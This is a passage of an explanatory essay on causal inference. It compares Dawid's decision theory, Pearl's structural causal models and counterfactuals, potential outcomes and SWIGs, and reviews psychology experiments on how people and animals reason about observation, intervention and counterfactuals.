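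The earlier 60/40 trial shows why counterfactuals may be unnecessary. Based on its results, treatment could have helped anywhere from 20 to 60 percent of patients, but a new patient from the same population doesn't need to know the exact share to decide. The chance of recovery is 60 percent with treatment and 40 percent without it, so a patient who only wants to recover should take the treatment.

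Dawid (2021), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, turns this reasoning into a general theory. Each available action a has a probability distribution P_a, which describes how the outcome might turn out after that action. A loss function L(y) states how bad each outcome is. The best action is the one with the lowest expected loss:

expected loss of a = the sum over all y of L(y) P_a(y)

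If failing to recover has a loss of 1 and recovering has a loss of 0, the expected loss is 0.4 with treatment and 0.6 without. Calculating these losses doesn't require knowing how the same patient's outcomes with and without treatment are related.

Dawid adds a "regime indicator", F, to learn from other people's records. It equals 1 if somebody imposes the treatment, 0 if somebody withholds it, and ∅ if patients and doctors choose as usual. F has no probabilities and only labels the circumstances that produced the data. The simplest assumption linking records to a decision is that the outcome is independent of F given the treatment received. This assumption is false in the drug model, because 74 percent of patients who take the drug under the doctors' rule survive, but only 25 percent do when an official imposes it. The assumption is true among patients with the same blood pressure, which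 gives the same adjustment formula as before without structural equations, exogenous variables or a do-operator.

In *Potential outcomes and decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, Dawid (2024) calls potential outcomes "totally inessential" at the second level, interventions, but says they "seem unavoidable" at the third, counterfactuals. His theory therefore offers a replacement for the do-operator but not for counterfactuals. He still considers the effect of a treatment on one individual metaphysical.

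### Questions about the past

One of Dawid's own examples is "My headache has gone. Is it because I took aspirin?" In *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference*, Pearl (2000) challenges Dawid to express the answer, a probability of necessity, without counterfactuals. Courts need the same kind of answer. In a US discrimination case, a judge may have to decide whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else the same.

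Pearl considers such questions scientific. We can use Ohm's law to calculate what the voltage across a resistor would have been with a different current, although nobody can pass two currents through it at once. He also suggests testing the aspirin claim over several headaches. If the claim is right, people whose headaches went away after they took aspirin should be more likely than average to benefit from it next time, provided their characteristics stay the same.

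That condition is reasonable for resistors but less so for patients. Suppose people with a recurring illness get a treatment in one episode and not in another, and 36 percent recover only when treated and 16 percent only when untreated. They might have fixed response types in those proportions, but the same figures would arise if every patient had a 60 percent chance of recovery in each treated episode and a 40 percent chance in each untreated one, independently of other episodes. Observing further episodes, which is impossible when the illness is fatal, would distinguish these explanations. But if the second is right, further episodes would not show what would have happened in the first one had the treatment been different.

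Pearl also argues that any counterfactual conclusion with practical consequences can be tested through those consequences. A court verdict is a counterexample, since it can ruin a company even if nobody ever learns whether the company's product caused a plaintiff's illness. His comparison with Ohm's law is a better defence. We trust what the law implies about a current that never flowed because other measurements support it, and evidence about how a drug works can support a counterfactual in the same way.

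Pearl and others have since proposed using counterfactual probabilities to choose treatments for individual patients. *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023), which Dawid co-wrote, calls this approach "dangerously misguided". The choice can depend on whether harming a patient counts for more than helping one. Suppose a doctor gives harm double weight. If the treatment in the 60/40 trial helps 20 percent of patients and harms none, its score is 20, so the doctor uses it. If it helps 60 percent and harms 40 percent, its score is 60 − 2 × 40 = −20, so the doctor withholds it. Withholding it lowers the recovery rate from 60 to 40 percent to avoid harms the trial could never have revealed. Dawid's rule would recommend treatment in both cases, which seems the better policy.

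### Counterfactuals that an experiment can sample

Experiments can test some counterfactuals, because not all of them concern two outcomes of one patient. Shpitser and Pearl said in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012, first published in 2007) that no experiment could reproduce both the evidence and an action that contradicts it, but Raghavan and Bareinboim show in *Counterfactual Realizability* (2025) that this is too pessimistic. Counterfactual randomisation, which records patients' choices before assigning treatment, shows how people who would have refused a treatment fare with it.

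Raghavan and Bareinboim assume that a unit can go through each causal mechanism only once. Even an antidote wouldn't return a patient to their state before taking a drug, because they might have developed a tolerance to it. To find out whether an experiment can sample a counterfactual, we list every variable in the counterfactual, the causes of those variables, and the conditions each would need. If the same variable would need two different conditions in one unit, no experiment can sample the counterfactual. Otherwise, an experiment can, as long as the experimenter can separately randomise the value each arrow in the causal diagram transmits.

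The earlier example, body-mass index on one diet and cholesterol on another, passes this test if the diets affect the two measures through separate causal paths. It fails if both measures depend on how many calories the person absorbed, because that number would need two values at once. The share of patients helped by a treatment always fails the test.

Some of the counterfactuals that pass can improve decisions. Raghavan and Bareinboim simulate a social-media user who wants to stay within a daily time limit on a platform that exploits her habits. She stays within it 65 percent of the time if she uses her phone or computer as she feels inclined, and 70 percent if she chooses at random. If she notes her inclination and then picks the device that works best on such evenings, she reaches 75 percent. Logging in on a random device first, to see which adverts appear, raises this to 80 percent.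 The 75 percent strategy is still consistent with Dawid's claim that decisions don't require two outcomes for one unit, because she knows her inclination before she chooses, and Dawid also has a variable for the treatment somebody intended to take.

In *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data*, Raghavan and Bareinboim (2026) prove that if no experiment could sample a counterfactual even in principle, a causal graph and experimental data can only give bounds on its probability unless further assumptions are made. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026), which presents a method for choosing which experiments to run, classifies such a probability as something a researcher may assume, because no trial can measure it. Dawid's objection thus holds for the share of patients helped in the 60/40 trial, but not for every third-level question.

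### Independence between worlds

Many models assume that the exogenous variables in different equations are independent, which may look to a statistician like the usual assumption of independent errors. Richardson and Robins (2023), in *Potential outcome and decision theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, object that independence across equations is untestable and that most causal conclusions don't need it.

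Wang, Richardson, Robins and colleagues count free parameters to measure how restrictive it is to assume independent exogenous variables. If schooling, enrolment and finding work in the job-training example are yes-or-no variables, each person has one value for schooling, two potential values for enrolment (with and without schooling) and four for work (one for each combination of schooling and enrolment). The joint distribution of these seven quantities has 2⁷ − 1 = 127 free parameters. Assuming no unmeasured confounding reduces this to 123 and is enough to calculate the average effect of the training. Assuming independent exogenous variables leaves only 19, with 1 for schooling, 3 for enrolment and 15 for work.

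One of the 104 extra restrictions is that whether someone would enrol if they had the schooling is independent of whether they would find work if they lacked it. No experiment can test this, because nobody can both have the schooling and lack it.

Richardson and Robins use single-world intervention graphs (SWIGs), which include potential outcomes but not these restrictions. To represent setting enrolment to a, we split the enrolment variable in two. One half, A, is the person's own choice and keeps the arrows into enrolment. The other half is the imposed value, a, and keeps the arrows out. Everything downstream becomes a potential outcome, so finding work becomes Y(a). The graph has three arrows:

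schooling → A, schooling → Y(a), a → Y(a)

The only path between A and Y(a) goes through schooling. By d-separation, the two are independent given schooling, which is the assumption needed to adjust for schooling. The do-operator replaces people's own choices with a set value, but a SWIG keeps both, so it can also represent how people who enrolled would have fared without the training. Y(1) and Y(0) never appear in the same graph, so the graph imposes no assumption about how they relate.

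This caution has a cost, because some effects are no longer calculable. Suppose a drug affects survival partly by changing blood pressure. Its natural direct effect is the difference it would make if each patient's blood pressure stayed as it would have been without the drug:

natural direct effect = P(Y(1, M(0)) = 1) − P(Y(0) = 1)

Y(1, M(0)) is the nested counterfactual described earlier, with M(0) for blood pressure without the drug. In these invented figures, half the patients have high blood pressure without the drug, and half survive without it. With the drug, 40 percent survive if an experimenter keeps their blood pressure high, and 80 percent if the experimenter keeps it normal. Pearl's mediation formula weights these two rates by how common each blood pressure is without the drug:

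P(Y(1, M(0)) = 1) = 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6

The natural direct effect is then a gain of 10 percentage points. But the formula relies on the assumption that a patient's blood pressure without the drug is independent of how that patient would respond with it. This would be false if a gene affected blood pressure only in untreated patients and survival only in treated ones. Such a gene wouldn't confound blood pressure and survival in either group, so researchers couldn't detect the problem from a trial that didn't measure the gene. Without the assumption, the 0.6 could be anything from 0.3 to 0.9, and the natural direct effect could range from a loss of 20 points to a gain of 40.

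Pearl accepts that such assumptions are unverifiable but says that people rely on them constantly. We assume the price of beans in China is independent of traffic in Los Angeles because we can't think of a mechanism connecting them. This is a good defence when someone has considered the possible mechanisms, but not when a researcher assumes independence for convenience. The definition of an SCM doesn't require independence. The drug model, for example, had a shared exogenous variable.

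Sometimes an experiment can replace the assumption. Raghavan and Bareinboim imagine an AI system that issues speeding tickets from traffic footage, and an auditor who suspects it of penalising certain car colours. Colour might also affect speed, because other drivers may react differently to a red car. The auditor can edit footage of a blue car so that it looks red but its speed is unchanged. The system's decision on the edited footage is the outcome needed to calculate the natural direct effect. This works because colour reaches the system only through the pixels. A comparable experiment with the drug would have to block its effect on blood pressure while leaving all its other effects in place.

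### Obesity, race and sex

The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán argues that "the effect of obesity on heart disease" is ambiguous until someone specifies how people's weight would change. Exercise, surgery and smoking can all reduce weight, but they affect the heart differently, so "not obese" has no single potential outcome. Wang and colleagues explain that an observed outcome can stand in for a potential outcome only if the treatment comes in one version. Hernán proposes asking about a specific intervention instead, such as an hour of exercise a day.

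Pearl defines do(X = x) as an operation on a model, so in his view we can delete the arrows into weight or race and calculate the result. He argues that the result is informative even if nobody could carry out the intervention, because it can help us work out the effects of things people can change. For example, if a diet affects the heart only through weight, its effect on the heart depends on how it changes weight and how weight affects the heart.

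But Pearl's answer depends on which variables the model includes. If smoking and exercise also affect the heart in ways other than through weight, an equation that predicts heart disease from weight alone will fail when people change their weight by either method. Adding smoking and exercise to the model makes do(weight) precise again, as a change in weight with both held fixed. There may be no health policy that could produce that change, so a health officer should still ask Hernán's question.

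The philosopher James Woodward takes a position between the two. He argues that an intervention doesn't have to be something humans could do. We can say that the moon causes tides because we have a clear idea of what would happen if its position changed, even though nobody can move it. But a causal claim is unclear if we can't say what change it refers to. "The employer rejected her because of her sex" could refer to a change in her sex from birth, which would alter her whole life, or to a change in what the employer believed.

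Experimenters can change what people believe about an applicant's race. In a well-known 2003 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers CVs with names that suggested different races. Raghavan and Bareinboim apply the idea to a simulated college that uses one model for admissions and another for scholarships. The college wants to know whether an admitted applicant who was refused a scholarship would have received one if they had been of another race. To answer this, it must show the two models different names for the same applicant. When the simulated college trained 1,000 pairs of models using ordinary interventional measures of fairness, about half the pairs still discriminated by more than 5 percentage points on the counterfactual measure. Training on the counterfactual measure almost always solved the problem.

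The method requires that only the name reveal an applicant's race. It measures how the models respond to perceived race, not how race may have affected the applicant's schooling.

### Changing one mechanism at a time

Even a clearly described intervention may change more than one equation. Nancy Cartwright doubts that real systems generally satisfy autonomy, the assumption that each equation would stay the same if somebody changed another. In a carburettor, one of her examples, several relations between air and fuel depend on the shape of the same chamber, so an engineer who reshapes the chamber to alter one relation also alters the others. In medicine, Wang and colleagues point out that giving a treatment may change how patients behave or report their symptoms.

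Defenders of autonomy reply that relations that can't change separately belong to one mechanism, and that a good model should represent them that way. The chamber's shape, for example, could be its own variable. This is a reasonable rule for building models, but by adopting it, defenders concede part of Cartwright's point, that the structure of the world doesn't guarantee autonomy and modelers have to check for it in each model.

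A poor choice of variables can also make an intervention ambiguous. In 2004, Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines gave the example of total cholesterol, which is the sum of a harmful kind and a protective kind, so the effect of raising it depends on which kind rises. In models with feedback loops, such as the one between price and demand, some interventions leave a potential outcome with no unique value. Modellers can often avoid this by using separate variables for each period, so that today's price affects tomorrow's demand.

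Some critics question the second level more broadly. Gelman (2019), in a blog review titled *“The Book of Why” by Pearl and Mackenzie*, doubts that the do-operator "makes sense as a general construct", although he agrees with the book that statisticians pay too little attention to qualitative assumptions about causes. In the comments he adds that in the problems he has seen, "everything is connected to everything else". If so, graphs will have few missing arrows, and researchers will rarely be able to calculate the effects of interventions from observational data, although those effects can still be well defined.

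Bareinboim and colleagues reply to sceptics such as Tim Maudlin that anyone who accepts that an SCM could represent a system has already accepted all three levels of the ladder, because the model determines the answers to questions at each level. This is correct, but it won't persuade Cartwright, who doubts that systems divide into separate mechanisms, or Dawid, who rejects the deterministic equations.

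### How SCMs compare with potential outcomes

Every SCM determines a set of potential outcomes, and we can also construct an SCM from potential outcomes. Suppose we know what value each variable would take for each unit under every setting of its direct causes. We can then define each exogenous variable as a unit's list of these values, and each equation as a rule that picks the value matching the actual causes. In this sense the two frameworks are formally equivalent, and a theorem in one has a counterpart in the other. But the equivalence requires that interventions on all the variables be well defined, and Hernán would deny that interventions on obesity are.

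In practice, the frameworks differ in how much a researcher has to assume:

| Approach | Which interventions must make sense | What it assumes about one unit in different worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Dawid's decision theory | Those relevant to the decision | Nothing |
| SWIGs | Those on a chosen list of variables | Nothing about how Y(1) and Y(0) relate |
| Potential outcomes in general | Those in the question, often just one treatment | Whatever the researcher adds, such as "no harm" |
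| SCM | Those on every modelled variable | The exogenous variables keep their values |
| SCM with independent exogenous variables | Those on every modelled variable | Also that potential outcomes of different variables are independent |

The potential-outcome approach suits randomised trials, where the design justifies the main assumption and researchers don't need equations for the rest of the system. With hospital records, a researcher using this approach has to assume that treatment is independent of the potential outcomes among patients with the same recorded characteristics. Pearl objects that nobody can judge this assumption by intuition. It is easier to ask whether doctors considered anything besides blood pressure when choosing a treatment. The researcher can then draw the answer as a graph and use it to check whether the required independence holds.

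But Yang and Bareinboim describe a trade-off in which the stronger assumptions that let a graphical model express more also make it harder to refute with data. Wang and colleagues recommend combining the approaches. A researcher can define the effect with potential outcomes, use a graph or equations to judge the assumptions, and then keep only the assumptions the calculation requires.

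## Do people distinguish observing from intervening?

Waldmann and Hagmayer ran four experiments to test whether ordinary people distinguish observing from intervening. Participants studied records of animals that nobody had interfered with, then predicted what would happen if somebody did.

### Finding a raised level and causing one

In the first experiment, 50 students in Göttingen read a hypothesis about five substances in the blood of chimpanzees. Half of them got this causal graph:

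pixin → histamine → gastran, pixin → xanthan → gastran, xanthan → sonin

Here histamine and sonin vary together because pixin is a common cause of both, but histamine has no effect on sonin. For the other students, the arrow between xanthan and gastran pointed the other way, which created a chain from histamine to sonin. All the students then saw the same list of 20 chimpanzees, ten with raised levels of all five substances and ten with normal levels of all five.

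Participants next imagined 20 new chimpanzees and estimated how many would have raised sonin. For the observational questions, a doctor examined the animals and found that they all had raised histamine, or that they all had normal histamine. For the interventional questions, the doctor gave them all an injection that raised or lowered it. The table gives the mean estimates, with the right answers under each graph in parentheses:

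| | Common-cause graph | Chain graph |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor finds raised histamine | 17.4 (20) | 17.4 (20) |
| Injection raises histamine | 8.5 (10) | 17.7 (20) |
| Doctor finds normal histamine | 3.0 (0) | 2.3 (0) |
| Injection lowers histamine | 4.8 (10) | 3.6 (10) |

Under the common-cause graph, an animal with naturally raised histamine must also have raised pixin, and therefore raised sonin. Injecting histamine gives no evidence about pixin, so only half of the injected animals should have raised sonin, the usual rate. The students' estimates fell by about half, as they should. Under the chain graph, the injection raises sonin, and the estimates hardly changed. No animal on the list had raised histamine and normal sonin, so students in the common-cause group were predicting a combination they had never seen.

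The students' answers averaged 8.5 animals with a standard deviation of 6.6, so many were far from correct. If some people answered 0, because they thought the injection "does nothing", and others answered 20, the mean could be close to 10 even though nobody had reasoned correctly.

Students also did badly when the injection lowered histamine. Half the animals should still have had raised sonin, because pixin still acts through xanthan, but the students' mean answer was only 4.8. Waldmann and Hagmayer suggest that students struggled because they had never seen a level fall below normal. Some said that lowering histamine below normal might also lower sonin below normal. This is wrong under the common-cause graph, because histamine doesn't affect sonin.

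The second experiment, with 48 new students, used three substances and data with exceptions. In the common-cause group, pixin caused both sonin and xanthan, while in the chain group, sonin caused pixin, which caused xanthan. Each effect was present 90 percent of the time when its cause was and 10 percent of the time otherwise. If sonin was found to be raised, xanthan should therefore be raised with probability 0.82, as in the rumour example, or in about 16 of 20 animals. The mean estimates were 14.8 animals in the common-cause group and 13.7 in the chain group. When an injection raised sonin instead, the estimates were 9.0 for the common cause (norm 10) and 14.0 for the chain (norm 16). Lowering sonin again led the common-cause group to underestimate, with a mean of 6.3 instead of 10.

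Someone who knew only that an injection breaks a link might do well in both experiments by guessing "half". That guess was wrong in the third experiment. A bacterium gave dogs both stomach trouble and antibodies, and had infected either 16 or 4 of the 20 dogs on the list. If somebody gives 20 new dogs a substance that causes stomach trouble, about 15 should have antibodies in the first case and 5 in the second. The mean estimates were 13.3 and 8.3, so the 32 participants used the infection rate, but not enough. The fourth experiment varied the strength of the causal links instead. Its evidence is weaker, because the difference between the interventional estimates was significant only on a one-tailed test.

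### Why associations don't explain the results

Associative theories cannot explain why the first experiment produced 8.5 for one group and 17.7 for the other. According to these theories, people learn links between events that occur together, and stronger links produce stronger expectations. Both groups saw the same 20 chimpanzees, so they should have formed equally strong links between histamine and sonin.

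Some associative theorists separate learning from signals, as when a bell predicts food, from learning from one's own actions, as when pressing a lever produces food. On this view, people can know that a barometer predicts storms and that moving its needle won't affect the weather, but they have to learn each fact separately. Waldmann and Hagmayer's participants had never injected an animal, so they had no learned links between injections and their effects. If they had applied their observational links to the injections, the common-cause group would have answered about 17.

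Participants got the graph from the experimenters, though, and could look at it while answering. The results show that people can apply a causal graph to a new question, but not that they can find the right graph for themselves. (Sloman and Lagnado's studies of "undoing" an event also described the causal relations to participants.)

### Learning a structure by acting on it

Finding the graph is much harder. Lagnado and Sloman (2002), in *Learning Causal Structure*, asked 33 students to work out how temperature, pressure and the launch of a rocket were related. The correct answer was that temperature affected pressure, which affected the launch. Each student did two similar tasks with different stories. In one they observed the results of 50 tests, and in the other they set one of the variables in each test.

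Observers overwhelmingly chose a graph in which temperature and pressure were independent causes of the launch, although their records contained no case of high pressure at low temperature. Interveners chose the correct chain more often than any other graph, but their choices overall did not differ significantly from guessing. They did better at recognizing that temperature makes no difference to the chance of a launch once the pressure is known to be high. In the intervention task, 19 of the 33 students gave equal probabilities with and without the temperature, compared with 8 of 33 in the observation task.

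The interveners also made an error that bears on the do-operator. At low temperature, the pressure was never high unless the student had set it high. When asked how likely high pressure was at low temperature, students gave roughly the frequency they had seen, including the tests in which they had set it high themselves. They may have failed to discount their own actions, or they may have thought the question was about raw frequencies, as Lagnado and Sloman point out.

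*The Advantage of Timely Intervention* (Lagnado and Sloman, 2004) reports four later experiments in which interveners again chose the right graph more often than observers. Two of the experiments ruled out the explanation that interveners had better information. The last supported a different explanation, that people treat whatever changes just after they act as an effect of the action. Someone could follow this sensible rule without understanding that an intervention cuts a variable off from its usual causes. So the advantage of intervening is not in itself evidence that people represent interventions as Pearl does.

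*Beyond covariation* (Lagnado, Waldmann and colleagues, 2007) argues that people generally infer causal structure from cues such as timing, intervention and prior knowledge, then use statistics to check it. This would explain why observers who had only frequency data did so badly. *Intervening in Time* (Bramley, Gerstenberg and colleagues) goes further and argues that timing and intervention are inseparable in everyday life. Causal Bayesian networks assume that causes come before effects but don't represent how long the effects take. Laboratory studies usually avoid this problem by presenting separate trials, but someone testing a medicine on themselves has to decide how long to wait before the next dose counts as a new test.

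*Causal Structure Learning in Continuous Systems* (Davis, Bramley and Rehder, 2020) came closer to such conditions by letting people move on-screen sliders that continuously influenced one another. People learned a good deal about the connections, but their errors suggested that they considered the sliders in pairs. Someone who does this with a chain A → B → C will notice that C responds to A and may wrongly add an arrow from A to C.

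### Are the levels stages of development?

The ladder suggests that children, and perhaps species, master observation before intervention. The evidence partly fits this. In *Just do it?*, Bonawitz, Ferranti and colleagues (2010) showed children a block that seemed to slide by itself until it touched a base. Then a toy plane, connected to the base by a wire, lit up and spun. Most toddlers (about two years old) and preschoolers (about four) soon began to look towards the plane the moment the block touched the base, so they had learned to predict what would happen.

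The experimenter then gave each child the block and asked, "Can you make the toy go?" Of the 16 preschoolers who had made the prediction, 10 moved the block to the base without help, but none of the 16 toddlers did. Fourteen toddlers moved it after the experimenter had nearly completed the action for them, but none of them then looked at the plane to see whether it would spin. Fourteen of the 16 preschoolers looked at the plane after moving the block, with or without a prompt.

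This is a clear gap between prediction and action, but not a general inability to reason about interventions. Toddlers succeeded when a person moved the block, when the objects touched each other, or when an adult described the event in causal words, such as "the block makes the toy go". Even in the version they failed, they were eager to make the plane spin once someone had shown them how.

Preschoolers also know something about when an action is good evidence. In *Young children infer causal strength from probabilities and interventions*, Kushnir and Gopnik (2005) used a box that lit up and played music when certain blocks were on top. Block A worked both times the experimenter tried it, and block B failed both times. The child then tried each block once, and only B worked. Overall, A had worked two times out of three and B only once, but just 21 percent of four-year-olds picked A as the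 better block. When the experimenter made the last two attempts as well, 63 percent picked A.

Children might have found their own actions more memorable. To test this, Kushnir and Gopnik ran another version with four- and six-year-olds, in which the experimenter flipped a switch on the box just as the child put down block B. The child's success then had another possible cause, and 69 percent favoured A, compared with 33 percent without the switch. These children seem to have grasped the problem of confounding. But the experiment compared their own actions with somebody else's, and both are interventions, so it doesn't show that they distinguish intervening from observing.

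Other abilities come later. In *Temporal information and children's and adults' causal inferences*, McCormack and Burns showed children and adults an event A followed by two others, B and C, which happened either together or one after the other. The timing affected six- and seven-year-olds' judgments about which events caused which, but not their predictions about the effects of an intervention. In adults it affected both. Children don't seem to reach the second level at a single age.

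Bonawitz and colleagues quote a thought experiment by Michael Tomasello and Josep Call, in which an ape sees the wind shake fruit from a tree. Tomasello and Call thought most primatologists would be astounded if the ape then shook the branch, having only watched the wind do it. Rats and other animals learn by trial and error what their own actions achieve, so acting on the world is not an advanced skill. The difficult step may be turning a regularity one has only watched into a new action. Bonawitz and colleagues reported that, as of 2009, no study had found a non-human animal doing this spontaneously, and one study suggested that dogs do not.

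In 2006 Aaron Blaisdell, Waldmann and two colleagues reported that rats can tell seeing from doing. The rats learned that a light went with both a tone and food. Afterwards they expected food when they heard the tone, but not when they had produced it themselves by pressing a lever. The light corresponds to air pressure in the barometer problem. Derek Penn and Daniel Povinelli criticised the interpretation in 2007, several of the original researchers published a defence in 2008, and Dominic Dwyer and two others published another criticism in 2009.

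The rats had to stop expecting an outcome when they acted, whereas the toddlers had to start expecting one. An animal that never applied observed regularities to its own actions would pass the rats' test and fail the toddlers'. To show causal reasoning, rats must therefore also expect food after producing a tone that causes it, just as Waldmann and Hagmayer's students had to give a high estimate for the chain.

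### When people see connections that the graph rules out

Adults who know the graph still make systematic errors on questions that involve no intervention. Many of these errors violate the Markov condition, which says that once we know a variable's direct causes, only its effects can tell us anything more about it. In a typical experiment, students learn that low interest rates cause both small trade deficits and high retirement savings. Once they know that rates are low, the level of savings should not affect their estimate for the deficit, but they think a small deficit is more likely when savings are high than when they are normal. According to *A Magic Act in Causal Reasoning* (2025), more than a dozen studies have found violations of this kind. They also occur in chains, where people treat the first variable as informative about the last even when they know the middle one.

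People also explain away too little. Cruz, Hahn and colleagues (2020) describe explaining away in *Explaining away, augmentation, and the assumption of independence*. Learning that an effect has occurred makes each possible cause more likely, but then finding one of the causes makes the others less likely again. Suppose a car fails to start if and only if its battery is flat or its tank is empty, and each has an independent probability of 20 percent. If the car won't start, the probability of a flat battery rises to 0.2/0.36, or 56 percent. If the tank then proves to be empty, the probability of a flat battery should return to 20 percent. In experiments, people's estimates usually fall by less than they should, and sometimes not at all. Even before they know whether the effect has occurred, people tend to think one cause makes the other more likely.

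The same tendency may have contributed to the errors about injections. Under the common-cause graphs, neither raising nor lowering the first substance should affect the second. Yet in Waldmann and Hagmayer's first two experiments, the estimates were about 3 or 4 animals higher after an injection that raised the first substance, as if the intervention had not fully removed the connection between the two.

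### Hidden mechanisms or too few samples?

One possible explanation is that people add a hidden common cause to the graph. If savings are normal despite low interest rates, a student may suspect that a recession has stopped low rates from having their usual effects, which would also make a small deficit less likely. The student would then be reasoning correctly by Pearl's rules, but with a different model from the experimenter's. Park and Sloman argued in 2013 that beliefs about mechanisms determine whether people respect the Markov condition.

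But people also violate the condition when interest rates are normal, and a recession then has no effects of low rates to stop. A student could imagine some other hidden cause in these cases, but one can nearly always find a hidden cause that fits the answers after seeing them.

Davis and Rehder, in *A Process Model of Causal Reasoning*, propose that people follow the graph they were given but take a shortcut. In their "mutation sampler", a person answers a question by imagining a series of complete cases, such as an economy with low rates, a small deficit and high savings. The series begins with a case that obviously fits the causal story, in which everything is present or everything is absent. At each step the person considers changing one randomly chosen variable, and makes the change with probability

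min(1, probability of the new case / probability of the current case)

If the new case is less likely than the current one, the person may stay with the current case and count it again. The final answer depends on how often each kind of case came up. After thousands of steps, the counts would match the true probabilities. Davis and Rehder suggest that people stop after about a dozen steps, so the starting cases have too much influence on the answer.

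An invented example shows how this violates the Markov condition. Suppose a cause is present, and each of its two effects then follows independently with probability 3/4. In 16 representative cases, 9 have both effects, 3 have only the first, 3 have only the second and 1 has neither. The first effect is present in 75 percent of the cases whether or not the second is. Someone who began with the case in which everything is present might count it 12 times instead of 9. The first effect would then be present in 80 percent of the cases with the second effect (12 of 15), but still in 75 percent of those without it (3 of 4).

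Davis and Rehder compared the sampler with a standard causal graphical model that makes no such errors, using data from 690 people in 19 experimental conditions. The sampler fitted better in all 19, even after a penalty for its extra parameter. This is limited evidence for the sampler, because the standard model cannot produce Markov violations and the researchers designed the sampler partly to explain them. A more informative result is that the fit got much worse when the series began with a random case. Letting the series jump to any case, instead of changing one variable at a time, worsened the fit much less.

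Predictions about new situations are a better test. In *Testing a Process Model of Causal Reasoning With Inhibitory Causal Links*, Rehder and Davis (2021) told half of their 72 students that low interest rates cause one effect and prevent the other. The cases that obviously fit this story have one effect without the other, so the sampler predicts that the error will reverse. The error did reverse in this group, as students generally thought one effect less likely when the other was present. Among students who learned that low rates prevent both effects, the error had its usual direction.

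*A Magic Act in Causal Reasoning* reports an attempt to make the error disappear. Students were told that low interest rates affected both the trade deficit and savings, which in turn affected job mobility. One group was told that every cause made its effect more likely. The other was told that either the deficit or savings made its effect less likely. No case fits all four statements in this second story, so the sampler has no obvious starting point and should show no bias. Even when they knew the interest rate, students in the first group let savings influence their estimate for the deficit, and vice versa, by an average of 9.6 points out of 100. In the second group the average was about 2.5 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

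This counts against the hidden-mechanism explanation. The links from interest rates to the deficit and to savings were the same in both groups, so a recession that weakened those links should have produced violations in both groups. But the evidence that the error vanished is only moderate. The data favoured no violation over some violation by a little under three to one, and in the second group the standard causal model fitted slightly better than the sampler.

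A cruder rule would also explain both new results. People might let associations spread along every path in the graph, even those blocked by a known variable, and reverse their sign at each preventive link. With one preventive link, the association between two effects of a common cause would then be negative. In the four-variable graph, the path through interest rates would stay positive and the path through job mobility would become negative, so the two may cancel.

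The variability of individual answers gives sampling some further support. A person who imagines a dozen new cases for each judgment will get a slightly different count each time, whereas a fixed rule for spreading associations would always give the same answer. Kolvoort, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Models of Variability in Probabilistic Causal Judgments*, had people repeat the same judgments and found that their answers varied more than random noise would explain. Of the models they compared, a version of the sampler that also takes account of prior beliefs fitted these answers best.

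## How do people reason about what would have happened?

In the firing-squad example, two marksmen, B and C, shoot if and only if their commander gives the order. They never miss, and either shot alone would kill the prisoner. Suppose the commander gives the order, both fire, and the prisoner dies. Would the prisoner have survived if B had not shot?

In *Back on track*, Gerstenberg, Bechlivanidis and Lagnado (2013) use this case to compare two rules. Pearl's rule, the three-step procedure for counterfactuals, treats "if B had not shot" as an intervention. We replace B's equation with "does not shoot" and leave the order as it was. C still receives the order and fires, so the prisoner still dies.

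In 2005 the philosopher Eric Hiddleston proposed a different rule, which psychologists call minimal-network theory. The rule is to consider the imagined worlds that obey the causal laws and otherwise differ as little as possible from what happened. B always obeys, so if B had not shot, the commander must not have given the order. In that case C would not have shot either, and the prisoner would have lived. Inferring a change in earlier causes this way is called backtracking.

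| | What happened | Pearl's rule | Hiddleston's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander gives the order | Yes | Yes | No |
| B shoots | Yes | No | No |
| C shoots | Yes | Yes | No |
| Prisoner dies | Yes | Yes | No |

Pearl's rule keeps everything before the shot unchanged, so if B had not fired, B would have disobeyed an order that B always obeys. Hiddleston's rule preserves B's obedience, which implies that the commander would not have given the order. If the marksmen only usually obeyed, B might have held fire despite an order, so Hiddleston's rule would imply only that the commander might or might not have given one. Pearl's rule would still imply that the commander gave the order.

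### Early evidence for Pearl's rule

Sloman and Lagnado (2002), in *Counterfactual Undoing in Deterministic Causal Reasoning*, gave 238 students in Texas a puzzle with the same graph as the firing squad. Some read that A causes B and C, that B and C each cause D, and that D occurred. They then answered two questions: if B had not occurred, would D still have occurred, and would A have occurred? Pearl's rule gives "yes" to both. Of these students, 80 percent said yes about D and 79 percent said yes about A.

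The other students read the same facts as if-then statements, such as "If A then B". Only 57 percent thought D would still be true if B were false, and 36 percent thought A would. By ordinary logic, "if A then B" and "B is false" imply that A is false, so many of these students were reasoning correctly. The comparison shows that people treat a causal statement differently from a logical one. The difference was smaller in a story about a robot powered by two beams of light, where 71 percent kept the earlier event fixed in the causal version and 55 percent in the if-then version.

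In another of their studies, 78 students read that every rocketship has a component A that causes a component B to operate. Asked whether A would still operate if B "were not operating", 68 percent said yes. The figure was 89 percent when the wording was "were prevented from operating". Almost everyone said B would not operate without A, so they had understood the direction of causation.

The word "prevented" makes it clear that something outside the rocket stopped B. Without it, B might also have been idle because A had stopped. The puzzle didn't say that the components were running, so a student could reasonably have taken the question to be about a rocket in which somebody had found B idle. Sloman and Lagnado make a similar point about an earlier study, where the wording left open why the event had not occurred.

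### Machines that always work

Later experiments found much more backtracking. *Explanations of Counterfactual Inferences* (Edwards and Rips, 2012) reports that when Rips asked people about simple machines in 2010, their answers fitted neither rule well but were closer to Hiddleston's. Edwards and Rips then ran two experiments, each with 32 students, on eight devices with the same four-part graph as the firing squad. All four components of each device were operating. In some devices a component "always" caused the next one to operate, and in others it "usually" did.

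One group of students imagined that a component "had not operated", and the other that it "had failed". They judged whether each of the other components would have operated (scored +1), would not have (−1) or might have (0). On the questions where the two rules disagree, someone who followed Pearl's would score +1 every time. The mean scores were:

| | Had not operated | Had failed |
|---|---|---|
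| First experiment | −0.27 | 0.17 |
| Second experiment | −0.25 | 0.27 |

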